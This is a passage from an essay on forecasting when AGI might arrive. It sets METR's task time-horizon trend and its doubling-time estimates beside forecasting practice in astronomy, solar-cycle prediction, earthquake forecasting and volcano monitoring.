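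METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long skilled people take. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

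Trends like this can forecast well over short periods, just as the Babylonians made useful predictions from a pattern they couldn't explain. For her January forecast, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied just under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case progress had sped up. She arrived at 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. She soon lost confidence in the forecast, but it now looks quite good, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

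Popper would have called the growth in time horizon a trend, not a law, because it holds only while the conditions behind it last. Its speed has already changed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Astronomers could not rely on their eclipse tables if the Moon's orbital period had nearly halved in a few years, as this doubling time has.

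The trend could also slow down. METR sees no sign of that yet, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. When an S-curve is fitted to the early part alone, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would shift a forecast date by only a little over four months at the current rate, because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings.

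It is harder to say how much improvement each doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Astronomers measure orbits in days and kilometres, so they don't have this problem.

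### From longer tasks to AGI

When the Babylonians extended their pattern, it gave them the date of another eclipse. Extending METR's trend gives the date of a longer software task. Someone still has to decide how long a task would amount to AGI, or to any other milestone. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when the 50% horizon would reach three possible thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

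| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months, the older rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year of work | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| A 40-year career | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

All these dates are earlier than those from the surveys, which is one reason why people who follow the trend closely expect AGI sooner than most researchers do. But the choice of row is a matter of judgement. When Kokotajlo and colleagues updated their forecasts in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers from three years to one, at 80% success, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The rest of the calculation resembles an astronomer's, but this step is elicitation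 from a single expert.

Every row may also be wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

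Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and real work, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimated the METR horizon of the companies' models from their scores on other benchmarks and compared it with their performance on real research work. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. If the gap stayed that wide, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, which is only a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, which could make the delay far longer. The comparison depends on converting one benchmark into another, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

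METR has started to test judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is a good guide to AGI, after allowing for a delay, if these abilities improve along with the checkable ones from a lower starting point, but it is of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive if they improve for different reasons or hardly at all. Such tests haven't been run for long enough to show which is the case.

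### When astronomers have to vote

Some questions about the sky also lack a tested model. The number of sunspots rises and falls over about eleven years. Satellite operators want to know how active each cycle will be because an active Sun can damage electronics and increase drag on satellites. Scientists know that the Sun's magnetic field drives the cycle but can't calculate its strength years ahead. NASA and the US weather agency NOAA therefore sponsor a panel of experts, who review many competing forecasts and agree on one.

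In December 2019 the panel forecast that Solar Cycle 25 would peak in July 2025, give or take eight months, with a smoothed sunspot number of 115, give or take 10. The peak came in October 2024, nine months early and just outside the panel's margin. The sunspot number was about 161, 40% higher than forecast. A rival team led by the solar physicist Scott McIntosh had forecast 233, about 45% too high.

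Simple averages would have done better than either. Adding eleven years to the previous peak, in April 2014, gives April 2025, six months off. The average height of the previous 24 peaks was about 179, only 11% too high. One cycle doesn't prove that the experts have no skill, and an earlier panel came close on the cycle before by forecasting a weak peak, when the long-run average would have been far too high. Still, like the wind experts and LEAP's panellists, the panel for the latest cycle gave a forecast that was too cautious and a range that was too narrow. Its members had records of two dozen complete cycles to learn from, while AGI forecasters have no past cases.

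So astronomers, like AI forecasters, predict some things badly. They hardly need to ask each other's opinion when they have a tested model, but without one they use something very like expert elicitation, and it goes wrong in familiar ways.

### Earthquakes and volcanoes

Seismologists once hoped to predict earthquakes from their regularity. Moderate earthquakes had struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about every 22 years. In 1985 scientists predicted the next one for around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. They covered the area with instruments, but the earthquake didn't come until September 2004. The pattern that had seemed convincing was based on only six earthquakes, and no one understood the fault well enough to know how much the intervals could vary.

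Most official earthquake forecasts now give probabilities over decades. The US Geological Survey and its partners put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay area between 2014 and 2043 at 72%. A builder can use this estimate without knowing the day or year of the earthquake. The model combines records of past earthquakes with measurements of how fast the faults are slipping. Where scientists disagreed about how faults behave, they kept the alternatives and weighted them by expert judgement, producing 1,440 versions of the long-term model.

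An AGI forecast could take the same form. Instead of naming a date, experts would weight the assumptions in explicit models of computing power, algorithms and investment. Readers could then see how each assumption affected the forecast. The forecast would still be less reliable than the earthquake figure, because seismologists can check their models against thousands of past earthquakes.

Volcanoes are probably the closest comparison, because warning signs usually precede an eruption. Moving magma causes small earthquakes, makes the ground swell and releases gas. After the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began to erupt in 1995, the scientists advising the island's government used Cooke's method to combine their judgements. They gave probabilities for particular events over the coming weeks or months, saw what the volcano did, and met again. This gave them the repeated feedback that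 Kahneman and Klein ask for, at least about that volcano.

Warning signs can also stop without the expected event. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at Pozzuoli, near Naples, rose by almost two metres amid swarms of earthquakes, and the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town, but there was no eruption. Rising benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons are warning signs in much the same sense. Volcanologists can look up how often similar unrest at other volcanoes ended in an eruption and how long it took, but forecasters have no such record for AGI. Experts who look at the same signs can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it is two years away or forty.
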